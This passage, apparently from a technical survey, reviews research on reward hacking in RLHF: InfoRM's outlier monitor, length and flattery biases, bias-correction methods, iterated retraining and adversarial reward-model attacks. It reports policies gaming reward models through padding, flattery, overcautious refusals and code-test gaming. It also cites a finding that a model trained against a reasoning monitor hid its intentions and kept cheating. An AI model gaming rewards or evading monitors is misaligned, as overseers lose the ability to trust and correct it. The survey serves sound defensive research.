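An ordinary reward model turns the language model's final internal state directly into a score. InfoRM adds an encoder that first condenses the prompt and response into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector. A small network then computes the score from that vector alone. The vector had 128 numbers in the best setting. For each number, the encoder produces an average and a spread, and the model draws the value at random from the distribution these define. This noise limits how much information the vector can carry.

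The principle is called the information bottleneck. In symbols, the encoder should maximise

$$I(Z;C) - \lambda\, I(T;Z \mid C)$$

where $T$ is the text of the two responses under comparison, $Z$ is their latent vectors and $C$ is the human's choice between them. $I(Z;C)$ is the mutual information between $Z$ and $C$, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The second term measures what the vectors retain about the text beyond anything the choice reveals, and $\lambda$ sets the price of retaining it.

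Nobody can compute these quantities exactly for real text, so training maximises a lower bound on the objective, known as a variational bound:

$$\log \sigma(r_w - r_l) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i \in \{w,\,l\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(z \mid y_i) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the scores of the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, so the first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second term penalises the distance between each response's latent distribution, $p(z \mid y_i)$, and a standard normal distribution, which is the same for every text.

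A latent number that does not depend on the text adds no penalty and carries no information. If a feature of the text moves the average of one number by one unit, the KL divergence is 0.5. Moving it up for one response and down for the other therefore adds a penalty of 0.1 per comparison when $\lambda$ is 0.1, the value that worked best. The feature is worth keeping only if it raises the average log-probability of the human choices by more than 0.1.

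Compression therefore removes details that don't help to predict labellers' choices, but it gives no reason to remove a bias that helps to predict them. If labellers tended to choose long answers, length would be a useful feature to keep and would take little information to encode. Policies trained with InfoRM nevertheless wrote much shorter answers than policies trained with a standard reward model. Miao and colleagues attribute this to people wanting detail rather than length, but the objective can separate the two only if the labellers' choices do.

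The compressed model, InfoRM, generalised somewhat better than the standard model. The follow-up paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), compared the two on Llama2-7B. Their accuracy was almost identical on new comparisons from the training source, at 73.7% and 73.6%. On RewardBench, which was not drawn from the training data, InfoRM scored 68.7% and the standard model 64.9%. With three other language models, the gain on RewardBench was between one and just over two percentage points.

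### Measuring distance from the starting model

Miao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label hacked answers, then plotted them in the latent space alongside the starting model's answers. Most hacked answers lay far from the starting model's. The same pattern appeared in the 2025 paper across four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and 15 sets of prompts.

It measures how far an answer lies from the starting model's answers with the Mahalanobis distance:

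$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (z-\mu)}$$

$\mu$ is the average latent vector of the starting model's answers, and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each entry varies and which entries vary together. Suppose one entry has a standard deviation of 10 and another, unrelated to it, has a standard deviation of 0.5. A shift of 5 counts as half a standard deviation in the first and ten in the second. Straight-line distance is the same for both shifts, and in a test on Llama2-7B it failed to separate hacked answers from normal ones.

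Miao and colleagues found that outliers in a standard reward model's representation were not a reliable sign of hacking, and concluded that the method works only with InfoRM. Other signals from inside a standard model may still work. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) computes an uncertainty score from a standard reward model's last layer. That score tracked the gap between proxy and gold reward better than an ensemble with a similar total number of parameters did.

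### Penalising outliers

The 2025 paper uses the distance in two ways. One is a penalty called IB latent regularisation (IBL), which changes the reward to $r(x,y) - \gamma D(z)$, where $\gamma = 0.1$ worked best. Like a KL penalty, IBL discourages drift from the starting model, but it measures drift in the features that predict preference rather than in word probabilities. A policy can therefore reword its answers freely if their latent vectors stay in the usual range.

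Miao and colleagues also derive the penalty from pessimism about the reward model. If the score is a weighted sum of latent features and the true weights lie within a known distance of the estimated ones, the worst-case score is the estimated score minus a multiple of a distance like $D(z)$. The derivation assumes that the starting model wrote the responses in the preference data, but in the experiments they came from Anthropic's public dataset. InfoRM's score was also not a simple weighted sum, so the derivation is a reason to try the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it works.

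GPT-4 judged the trained policies' answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that the first-named method won and lost; the rest were ties. "Helpful" and "harmless" refer to the two halves of Anthropic's test data.

| Model | InfoRM against standard reward model with KL penalty, helpful | Same, harmless | InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with KL penalty, helpful | Same, harmless |
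|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64–10 | 35–28 | 57–13 | 30–24 |
| Llama3-8B | 63–12 | 25–27 | 62–17 | 32–26 |
| Mistral-7B | 71–9 | 38–33 | 51–16 | 33–27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62–15 | 30–38 | 51–17 | 32–28 |

InfoRM won easily on helpful prompts. On harmless prompts, where Miao and colleagues found hacking more common, InfoRM alone lost to the ordinary KL penalty with two of the four language models. Adding IBL turned both losses into wins, 42–19 with Llama3 and 34–27 with Qwen. In the last two columns, only the penalty differs, and IBL's advantage is large on helpful prompts but modest on harmless ones.

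### Stopping when outliers appear

The second use is a statistic called the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP), which a developer can compute at intervals during training:

1. Run the starting model's answers and the current policy's answers through InfoRM's encoder.
2. Compute each policy answer's squared distance, $D^2$, from the starting model's average.
3. Find the probability that one of the starting model's own answers would lie at least that far away. If the latent vectors are normally distributed, this comes from the chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has numbers.
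4. Flag the answer if the probability is below 0.01. MOP is the share of the policy's answers that are flagged.

With 128 latent numbers, the starting model's answers have an average squared distance of 128, and the threshold is about 168. An answer is therefore flagged if it is more than about 15% further from the centre than a typical one. An unchanged policy should have a MOP of about 1%, but the rate of false alarms may differ because real latent vectors are not exactly normal, and Miao and colleagues transform them to make outliers more distinct and filter out extreme samples.

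When policies trained against a standard reward model, MOP stayed low at first and rose sharply later. Because MOP measures outliers, its rise necessarily coincided with their appearance. GPT-4's ratings of the policies also fell late in training, which is more informative.

MOP was also useful for choosing settings. On Llama2-7B, it rose late in training when $\lambda$ or $\gamma$ was below 0.1 and stayed low at 0.1 or above. GPT-4's ratings were best at 0.1 for both. A developer could therefore have used MOP to find good settings without human ratings, whereas Ouyang and colleagues needed human ratings to tune their KL penalty.

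In the experiment that matters most for the case against fixed defences, Miao and colleagues trained Llama2-7B against a standard reward model and used MOP to decide when to stop. GPT-4 rated the resulting policy much better than one trained to the end. It also beat a policy trained with a KL penalty, on both general instructions and helpfulness prompts, even though the researchers had tuned that penalty by hand.

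The reward model and the encoder stayed fixed throughout, and the monitor worked without a list of exploits. Beigi and colleagues group InfoRM's training objective with defences that are one-off repairs or require prior knowledge of a bias. That describes the reward model fairly, but it omits the monitoring already included in the 2024 paper.

That paper used an earlier statistic, which grouped the policy's answers into clusters and measured how far each cluster lay from the nearest answer by the starting model. Training would stop if the statistic changed by more than ten times its average previous change. If it had moved by an average of 2 points between checks, a jump of more than 20 would end the run, but a steady rise of 2 points per check never would, however high the total climbed. The researchers acknowledge that their monitoring lags behind the hacking and requires generating answers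 to a separate set of prompts.

The early-stopping run had an important advantage because nothing in training rewarded the policy for keeping MOP low. Wang and colleagues stress that the value of a detection signal depends on whether training also optimises against it. IBL penalises the distance used to calculate MOP, so it weakens MOP as a warning, just as a variance penalty weakens ensemble disagreement as a warning. A developer who wants an independent warning would do better to keep InfoRM out of the reward.

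### What counted as hacking

MOP needs no list of exploits, but the evidence that it works relies on GPT-4's judgements, which were based on such a list. GPT-4 was instructed to look for three kinds of hacking: severe repetition, overcautiously refusing harmless requests, and straying off the subject. In one example, a question about soil for cacti received a reasonable answer followed by good wishes and advice on moving succulents outdoors. GPT-4 would have counted any other kind of exploit as a normal answer.

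*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), a related paper by largely the same team, checked the labels against human judgement. Two experts examined 200 conversational answers and agreed with GPT-4 on 97.5% of them. But the experts were looking for much the same three behaviours, so the check shows that GPT-4 applied the definition well but doesn't establish whether the definition was complete.

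The same paper's summarisation test is stronger evidence for outlier detection. The researchers could not describe hacked summaries precisely enough for GPT-4 to identify them, so they used InfoRM's outliers as the labels. These labels matched the experts' judgements in 95% of 200 cases. The experts also counted copying the original post as hacking, which was not on GPT-4's list. The 95% figure would be more informative alongside the share of summaries that were hacked, because if only 5% were, a detector that never flagged anything would score the same.

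Beigi and colleagues tested InfoRM on exploits outside GPT-4's list, though only as a reward model, without IBL or MOP. On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the sycophancy rate from 34.1% to 67.6%, while InfoRM held it to 43.7%. Gaming of code tests rose from 3.8% to 56.9% with ordinary training and to 36.1% with InfoRM. InfoRM prevented about 70% of the increase in sycophancy but only 40% of the increase in code gaming. It also lowered the helpfulness score from 79.2 to 65.2, a larger drop than one would expect from the GPT-4 comparisons in the InfoRM papers. Beigi and colleagues were promoting a rival method, a detector trained on the reward model's internal features, so they had less reason to tune InfoRM carefully.

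### Exploits that look ordinary

The distance is calculated separately for each answer, so it does not reflect how often the policy gives a familiar kind of answer. In the three-answer example, the starting model flatters the user 2% of the time. If the 1% threshold is accurate, at least half of those flattering answers fall inside it. A policy that gave only flattering answers inside the threshold would have a MOP of zero. A KL penalty would at least discourage the change in frequency.

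Flaws in the preference data cause a related problem. If labellers rewarded flattery, the bottleneck would keep it because it predicts their choices, and a slightly more flattering answer would look slightly better. Beigi and colleagues caution that their own detector may also miss exploits that follow the direction of human preference or come from faulty preference data. Extreme flattery might still show up as an outlier, because few of the starting model's answers would resemble it.

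Using InfoRM only as a monitor means it can miss another kind of exploit. Suppose a standard reward model overrates a formatting quirk that InfoRM has discarded as irrelevant. The policy can exploit the quirk to raise its reward, but InfoRM's latent vector will barely change. When InfoRM supplies the reward, exploiting the quirk adds almost no reward, but the monitor is no longer independent of training.

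Outliers, like answers on which an ensemble disagrees, can also be unusually good. In these experiments, the answers GPT-4 labelled normal stayed close to the starting model's, so stopping at the first surge of outliers lost little.

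## Removing known biases from the reward

InfoRM's monitor flags unusual answers without anyone specifying what is wrong with them. Targeted debiasing requires the developer to have noticed the bias first. This is a greater limitation if unknown biases cause much of the damage, or if the policy starts exploiting another bias once one is removed.

### How much of the reward gain is length

Length is the best-studied bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained seven-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of preferences: human judgements of answers to general questions (WebGPT), upvotes on technical questions from Stack Exchange, and machine-generated preferences between assistant replies. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average WebGPT answer from 100 to 230 tokens (words or parts of words), the average technical answer from 203 to 257, and the average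 assistant reply from 59 to 94.

To separate length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. Gains at a fixed length accounted for only 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on assistant replies and 53% on technical questions. The WebGPT figure is fragile because the trained policy's answers were so much longer that few bins contained answers from both before and after training. With a stronger KL penalty, the lengths overlapped more and the WebGPT share was 15%.

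Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. A panel of simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, preferred the resulting WebGPT policy to the starting model 56% of the time, against 58% for the policy trained on the learned reward. In the other two settings, the length-only reward did one percentage point better than the learned reward. Any preference the judges have for long answers can't fully explain these results, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer WebGPT answers than the length-trained policy wrote, but won only 48% of comparisons.

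No remedy worked in all three settings. A stronger KL penalty, rescaled rewards and skipping overlong answers each shortened WebGPT answers to between 120 and 128 tokens. The judges still preferred these answers in 45% to 49% of comparisons with the standard policy's, so the extra hundred tokens had improved the standard policy's answers very little. A direct length penalty stopped the reward from rising at all in two settings. In the third, it cut replies from 94 to 72 tokens, but they won only 44% of comparisons with the standard policy's.

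The researchers also balanced the preference data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. This worked very well on technical questions, where the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and the judges preferred the new policy's much shorter answers 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On assistant replies, the correlation hardly changed.

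The original preferences favoured longer answers only slightly, since always choosing the longer answer would have matched between 56% and 63% of them. The reward models exaggerated this bias. Their confidence was low on most training examples, and in most of the few where it was high, the longer answer was the preferred one.

### Giving length its own output

*ODIN* builds the correction into the reward model. The model's last layer has two outputs, or heads, that read the same internal representation: a quality score $r^Q$ and a length score $r^L$. Training fits the sum of the two to the labellers' choices and adds a loss that pushes length into one head:

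$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r^Q, L)\big| - \rho(r^L, L)$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch of training answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score's correlation with length is 0 and the length score's is 1. Another loss keeps the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they use different features.

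After this training, the developer discards the length head and trains the policy on the quality score alone. The length head is useful until then because it accounts for the labellers' preference for long answers, a real pattern in the data that the quality head would otherwise have to fit.

The researchers tested the method on human-ranked conversations. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. They also tried a plain penalty, which subtracts a fixed amount for every token. It improved GPT-4's ratings at a given length, but less than the two-headed model did. A fixed penalty per token can cancel only a linear relationship between reward and length, and that relationship shifts as the policy's answers change. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred the two-headed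 model's policies to those trained with the plain penalty.

The near-zero correlation overstates how much length bias was removed. Labellers had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The quality head agreed with them on 82.4% of those pairs, but on only 45.4% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter answer. It therefore scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of all pairs, compared with 78% for the standard reward model. This is probably because the training loss pools answers to many prompts. A score can be uncorrelated with length across the whole pool and still favour the longer of two answers to the same prompt, which is the comparison that reinforcement learning acts on.

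### Five reward models, five biases

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) checked whether newer reward models still had such problems. They tested three models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one from 2023 built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To test for length bias, they paired wrong answers to school mathematics problems with correct ones, each about 170 to 180 words long. They then had a language model pad the correct answers to about 480 words, which should not change how often a reward model picks them. For overconfidence, they added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers and measured the drop in accuracy across four sets of questions. For flattery, they had the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model could otherwise get right. The table shows the results and the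 effect of a correction.

| Reward model | Picks correct answer, short | Padded | Padded, corrected | Points lost to hedging | Hedging, corrected | Sides with mistaken user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 | −3.6 | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 | −1.5 | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 | 1.8 | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 | 0.5 | 58% |
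| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 | 0.8 | 31% |

The DeBERTa model has the classic bias towards long answers. It could not tell correct answers from wrong ones at normal length, but it picked the correct answer 84% of the time when that answer was the longer one. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often prefer a short wrong answer to a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected.

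The other two biases were new findings for reward models. Accuracy varied with the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice list, with a standard deviation of 1 to 28 percentage points. Rewards also correlated, positively or negatively, with how closely an answer matched the style of a particular language model. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but all five reward models favoured the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37.

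### Subtracting a direction

The correction needs no retraining. The researchers collect pairs of answers that differ mainly in the unwanted feature, such as the same answer with and without a hedge. They average the reward model's final internal state over each group and subtract one average from the other, which gives a direction $p$, scaled to length one. For any new answer with internal state $h$, they remove the part that lies along that direction before computing the score:

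$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

The strength $\alpha$ is usually 1. If the score is a weighted sum of the internal state, with weights $w$, it changes by $-\alpha\,(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$. The first bracket measures how strongly the answer shows the feature, and the second measures how much the reward model rewards it. The size and sign of the change therefore depend on the reward model's own weights, so the same procedure can lower the scores of padded answers in one model and raise them in another.

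The correction nearly eliminated the loss from hedging and narrowed the length gap in every model, though the improvement for Skywork-Llama-8B was too small to be statistically reliable. It reduced answer-order bias in some models and had no effect on it in others. Average accuracy on RewardBench2, a general test of reward models, fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers corrected for length, hedging and order together.

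The correction also weakened a useful preference. Skywork-Llama-8B had always preferred a plain correct answer to a hedged one on mathematics questions it could solve, but afterwards it did so only 60% of the time. In a related test, the researchers tried to make the reward models prefer statements of high confidence only when the answer was right. At full strength, the intervention raised the correlation between confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another.

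Flattery was hard to correct. On one set of questions, the correction reduced Skywork-Qwen-8B's rate of siding with mistaken users from 36.5% to 16.0%, but it also reduced the model's rate of accepting a correct suggestion, on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The AllenAI model sided with mistaken users on mathematics more often after the correction than before. Length and hedging are visible in the text of an answer, but agreement is flattery only if the user is wrong, so removing a direction for agreement removes justified agreement as well as flattery. Fein and colleagues argue that a simple correction cannot remove the style bias either, because style is entangled with content.

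### Whether the policy finds another bias

Most of this evidence comes from scoring fixed answers. Fein and colleagues came closest to optimisation when they had each reward model choose the best of 64 answers. Correcting for length raised average accuracy on mathematics from 62.1% to 62.8%, and the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model. They also re-tested an earlier length correction by Huang and colleagues, which cut the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. After this correction, however, the four newer models gave higher rewards to shorter answers to the same prompt.

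In *Reward Bias Substitution*, largely the same team (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model against the reward model Skywork-Llama-8B, with a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and four runs at each setting. The strongest penalty shortened answers from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on trivia questions, which it answered in its own words, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not change. The runs without a penalty kept the starting model's confidence and accuracy, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the drop in trivia accuracy.

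This is the best direct evidence that suppressing one bias can worsen another, but it doesn't quite establish that the policy switched from one exploit to another. At the strongest setting, the penalty subtracts 0.8 points for a hedge of about ten tokens, so it rewards the policy for dropping hedges even if they don't affect the reward model's score. Shorter answers may also leave the policy fewer tokens for working out what is true. Flattery, the obvious replacement exploit, did not change significantly. The experiment covers one small policy and one reward model.

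The formula for the optimal policy shows when to expect such side effects. If a developer adds a small charge of $\lambda$ per token, the average of any other trait $f$ changes by approximately

$$\Delta f \approx -\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\operatorname{Cov}(L, f)$$

where the covariance is taken over the policy's answers to a given prompt. Every trait that is commoner in short answers becomes more frequent, whether it is good or bad. This happened in the three-answer example, where the charge for padding made both flattery and good answers more common. A developer can estimate the covariance from a sample of answers before training, although the approximation gets worse as the penalty grows.

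The covariance between length and flattery may well be negative. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. A length penalty would therefore tend to favour those replies, though no policy was trained on these prompts to confirm this.

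They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. In their example, the reward is the sum of length, a second bias and true quality, and the correction removes length. This raises true reward if the starting policy's longer answers tend to be worse, and lowers it if they tend to be better. Only the starting policy differs between the two cases, so the scores on the fixed set are identical.

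The paper's definition of substitution is broader than the name suggests because it counts any change in another bias, including a decrease. In the proof's example of "harmful" substitution, the second bias falls by a third. Reversing the sign of one correlation makes that bias double instead, so the theorem still holds under a stricter definition that counts only increases.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend comparing policies optimised with and without the correction, and measuring at least length, confidence and flattery in both. They surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported evidence to rule out substitution. The papers on twelve of these methods reported better results from optimised policies but did not track a stated set of other biases. The recommended test requires some measure of true reward, and it can rule out only the side effects it measures.

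Other training results seem more favourable to targeted fixes. Policies trained with *ODIN* matched the starting model on MMLU and did slightly better on TruthfulQA, which tests resistance to common misconceptions. But both tests were multiple choice, and the length penalty did no visible harm in that format either.

### The case for fixing known biases

One argument for targeted fixes is that the same exploits keep coming back. Length grew in all three 2023 experiments, and *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training doubled the average answer length of a newer model, Qwen3-8B, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A reward rescaled for length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on a chat benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8. A fix for padding is therefore useful across many training runs, even though it does nothing about exploits that nobody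 has identified.

Such fixes also need little work or data. A length penalty adds one term to the reward, and Fein and colleagues built most of their corrections from about 500 examples per set of questions. Developers can check whether a length penalty has its intended effect by counting words, whereas checking a KL penalty or an ensemble requires access to the true reward.

Evidence that another bias can replace a corrected one is a reason to measure more after each fix, but only a weak reason to leave a known bias alone. A policy trained on a reward that still favours length has an incentive to pad its responses. The overcorrected reward models are a more practical warning, because their developers targeted the right bias but corrected it too far. Catching overcorrection requires repeating the test after each correction. Finding the next bias takes further work, which some newer methods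 automate by writing penalties during training.

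## Retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs

Retraining the reward model requires less foresight than correcting a known bias. The developer has people compare the policy's latest answers, trains a new reward model on their choices and optimises again. Researchers call this loop iterated RLHF. If the policy has started padding its answers, labellers who dislike the padding will choose other answers, and the new reward model will learn to score padding lower even if nobody has identified the problem. Iterated RLHF is the oldest adaptive defence against reward hacking. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model during policy training in 2019.

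### Why fresh comparisons help

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, made this retraining routine at Anthropic, with new reward models and policies roughly every week. They had found that reward models became less reliable as scores rose. In one test, they split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half and optimised a policy against one of them. Both models gave the policy similar scores at first, but later the model that wasn't used in training the policy gave it lower scores than the other did.

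The researchers blamed a shortage of very good answers in the comparison data. Their best policy could produce such answers, so they had crowdworkers compare its outputs and mixed the new comparisons with the old. They then trained a new reward model and a new policy instead of continuing with the previous ones.

The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning suggests how large the benefit could be. Suppose a developer covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and the gains from the rounds add up. Suppose also that each new reward model is as reliable around the latest policy as the first one was around the starting model. The gain in gold reward is then

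$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - b\log d + b\log k)$$

With the earlier illustrative values of $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.2$, a single run to a distance of 10 gains 0.39, while four rounds of 2.5 gain 3.17 in total. The second figure is optimistic because later rounds usually have less room for improvement. Gao and colleagues predicted that iterating would reduce the harm from pushing the policy towards unfamiliar answers, but they did not expect it to reduce the loss from favouring answers whose scores were too high because of random error.

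To check that the benefit did not come merely from having more data, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies, each with a reward model trained on about 44,000 comparisons. One set of comparisons covered answers written mostly by models that had not been through reinforcement learning. The other set drew equally on that source, on answers that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and on answers from earlier RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture.

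Predicting crowdworkers' preferences became harder as the answers improved. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices on 74% of held-out comparisons from the original source but on only 67% of those from the iterated policies. Crowdworkers' ratings of the new policies also still did not match the reward models' predictions.

### Four rounds with a simulated labeller

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, made the first systematic study of how overoptimisation changes from round to round. Each round of their experiment had four steps:

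1. The latest policy writes two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model picks the better one.
2. The researchers combine these comparisons with earlier ones and train a new reward model from the same base model.
3. They use the new reward model alone or combine it with its predecessors.
4. They choose a starting policy and train it for 6,000 steps.

The steps leave three choices about what to carry over from earlier rounds:

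| Carried over | Options tested |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Newest only, all of them, or a sample from every round that keeps the total constant |
| Reward models | Newest only, the mean or minimum of all their scores, or one model with their averaged weights |
| Starting policy | The original supervised model, the last policy, or a blend of the last policy and the model it started from |

Wolf and colleagues used a policy with 410 million parameters, reward models with 70 or 160 million, and a gold model with seven billion. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for almost every combination. Their KL coefficient was only 0.0001, so very little restrained the policy.

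In the first round, the gold score collapsed at high KL, turning negative beyond about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL under all three ways of combining the comparisons, as long as the policy restarted from the supervised model each round. One of these methods used only the newest 1,000 comparisons, the same number as in the first round, so fresh comparisons helped even without a larger dataset.

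Pooling all the comparisons worked best, especially at KL values between 50 and 200. Some of that advantage must come from the amount of data, since the pooled reward model had four times as much by the last round. A constant-sized sample from every round did only slightly better than the newest comparisons alone. Combining the reward models instead of the data helped little with the smaller reward models. With the larger ones, taking the mean or minimum of their scores nearly matched pooling by the fourth round.

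Improvements tailed off after about three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained under every option. The average proxy and gold scores moved closer together, but averages can hide large errors on the highest-scoring answers, which have the most influence on the policy. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy had drifted far enough.

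The starting policy for each round determined whether a run could recover from early damage. When each round continued from the last policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. With the same method of sampling comparisons, policies that restarted from the supervised model improved every time. Wolf and colleagues attributed the failure to falling entropy, meaning that the policy's answers had become so uniform that reinforcement learning had few alternatives to favour. Blending the last policy with its starting point gave steady improvement on average but did not rescue the most badly damaged runs. A better reward model therefore does not by itself repair a policy that a worse one has damaged. Restarting avoids this problem but discards what the policy has learned, which limits how far it can improve.

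These results suggest that retraining can help against exploits that a labeller can recognise. But the same gold model labelled the comparisons and measured the outcome, so the experiment could not detect exploits that the gold model scored too highly.

### Searching for exploits in advance

A developer can also look for exploits before the policy finds them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, describe a method called Adv-RM, which trains a separate language model to attack the reward model. The attacker earns

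$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_1$ is the score from the target, the reward model under attack, and $r_2$ is the score from a second reward model, both rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. $T(x)$ is the average score the target gives the starting model's answers to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer scoring below $T(x)$ always earns less than one scoring above it. The researchers tried values of $\lambda$ between 8 and 12, so a low $r_2$ matters much more than a high $r_1$.

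Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. Gibberish that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model gives the attacker a reward of 21. A good answer that scores 2 with both gives it −18, so the attacker learns to avoid such answers.

Bukharin and colleagues kept the attacks that passed the threshold and made the two models disagree unusually strongly. They paired each one with an ordinary answer from the starting model, marked the ordinary answer as preferred, and added about 1,000 of these pairs to the training data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working.

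No person checks the new labels, so the method depends on strong disagreement being a sign of a bad answer. A test with a gold reward model supported this. The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on the starting model's answers and −0.70 on the attacker's. Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of low quality when it is extreme, but not when it is moderate.

The attacks worked well against large public reward models. Human annotators judged 50 pairs for each model. They disagreed with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model on 100% of pairs, and with two Nvidia models, with 70 and 340 billion parameters, on 83% and 79%. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the smaller Nvidia model to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the larger one to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly or not at all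 to the others.

Policies trained against the hardened reward models kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as usual. Their best gold score was only a little higher, so the main benefit was a longer period of safe training, as with PAR. Adding many more than 1,000 attack pairs made the resulting policies worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attributed to a lack of variety in the attacks. The full procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for standard RLHF.

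Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM's search can miss answers that every reward model overrates. This follows from its formula. If both reward models give a flattering answer a score of 2, the attacker earns −18, the same as for a good answer with those scores, so training steers it away from flattery. Errors shared between reward models therefore limit Adv-RM, as they limit ensembles. After being hardened against the attacker's discoveries, the reward model also stays fixed while the real policy trains, so the defence does not adapt to what the policy discovers.

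### Labels and delay

Wolf and colleagues' gold model could label as many answers as they wanted, but human labelling takes time and money in every round. If a developer pools the comparisons from successive rounds, training the reward model also takes more compute each time. Even with such small models, four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU for each seed and combination of options.

The reward model stays fixed between rounds of retraining, and the 6,000 steps in Wolf and colleagues' first round were enough for the policy to overoptimise badly before the first correction. *Cooper* (2025) shortens this delay by updating the reward model alongside the policy. On a set of mathematics problems, a policy trained against a fixed reward model began earning almost the maximum reward around step 120, while its accuracy dropped from 58% to below 52%. With continual updates, the reward stayed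 near 0.5 and accuracy finished at 58%. But a simple rule can check the answers to such problems, and a policy trained with that rule as its reward also improved steadily. No check that fast exists for whether a reply is too flattering. Baldo and colleagues instead avoid the delay by leaving the reward model unchanged and writing new penalties that apply from the next batch of answers.

Companies run the loop for long periods despite the cost. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chat models for the AI characters on Meta's apps. In each cycle, Meta gathered new conversations with its latest model, had annotators rank alternative responses by how engaging they were, and trained reward models on the rankings. In week-long trials, seven of the eight publicly deployed versions increased users' engagement, and one of them raised a measure of engagement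 depth by 19.4%. Because the trials measured engagement, which Meta was trying to raise, they would not have exposed an exploit that users enjoyed.

### Whether policy and evaluator learn the same mistakes

Wang and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots is a more basic objection, but the two studies they cite give it only weak support. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, overoptimisation shrank from round to round. Baker and colleagues studied a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When training rewarded the model for satisfying the monitor, the model learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. That result is serious, but it shows a policy adapting to its evaluator rather than the two converging.

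Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, offer better evidence. They point out that the policy's answers decide what the next reward model learns from, while ordinary training considers only the current scores. A policy that took the next round into account would avoid overrated answers, because retraining will soon lower their scores. Gauthier and colleagues approximate this foresight by changing the reward to

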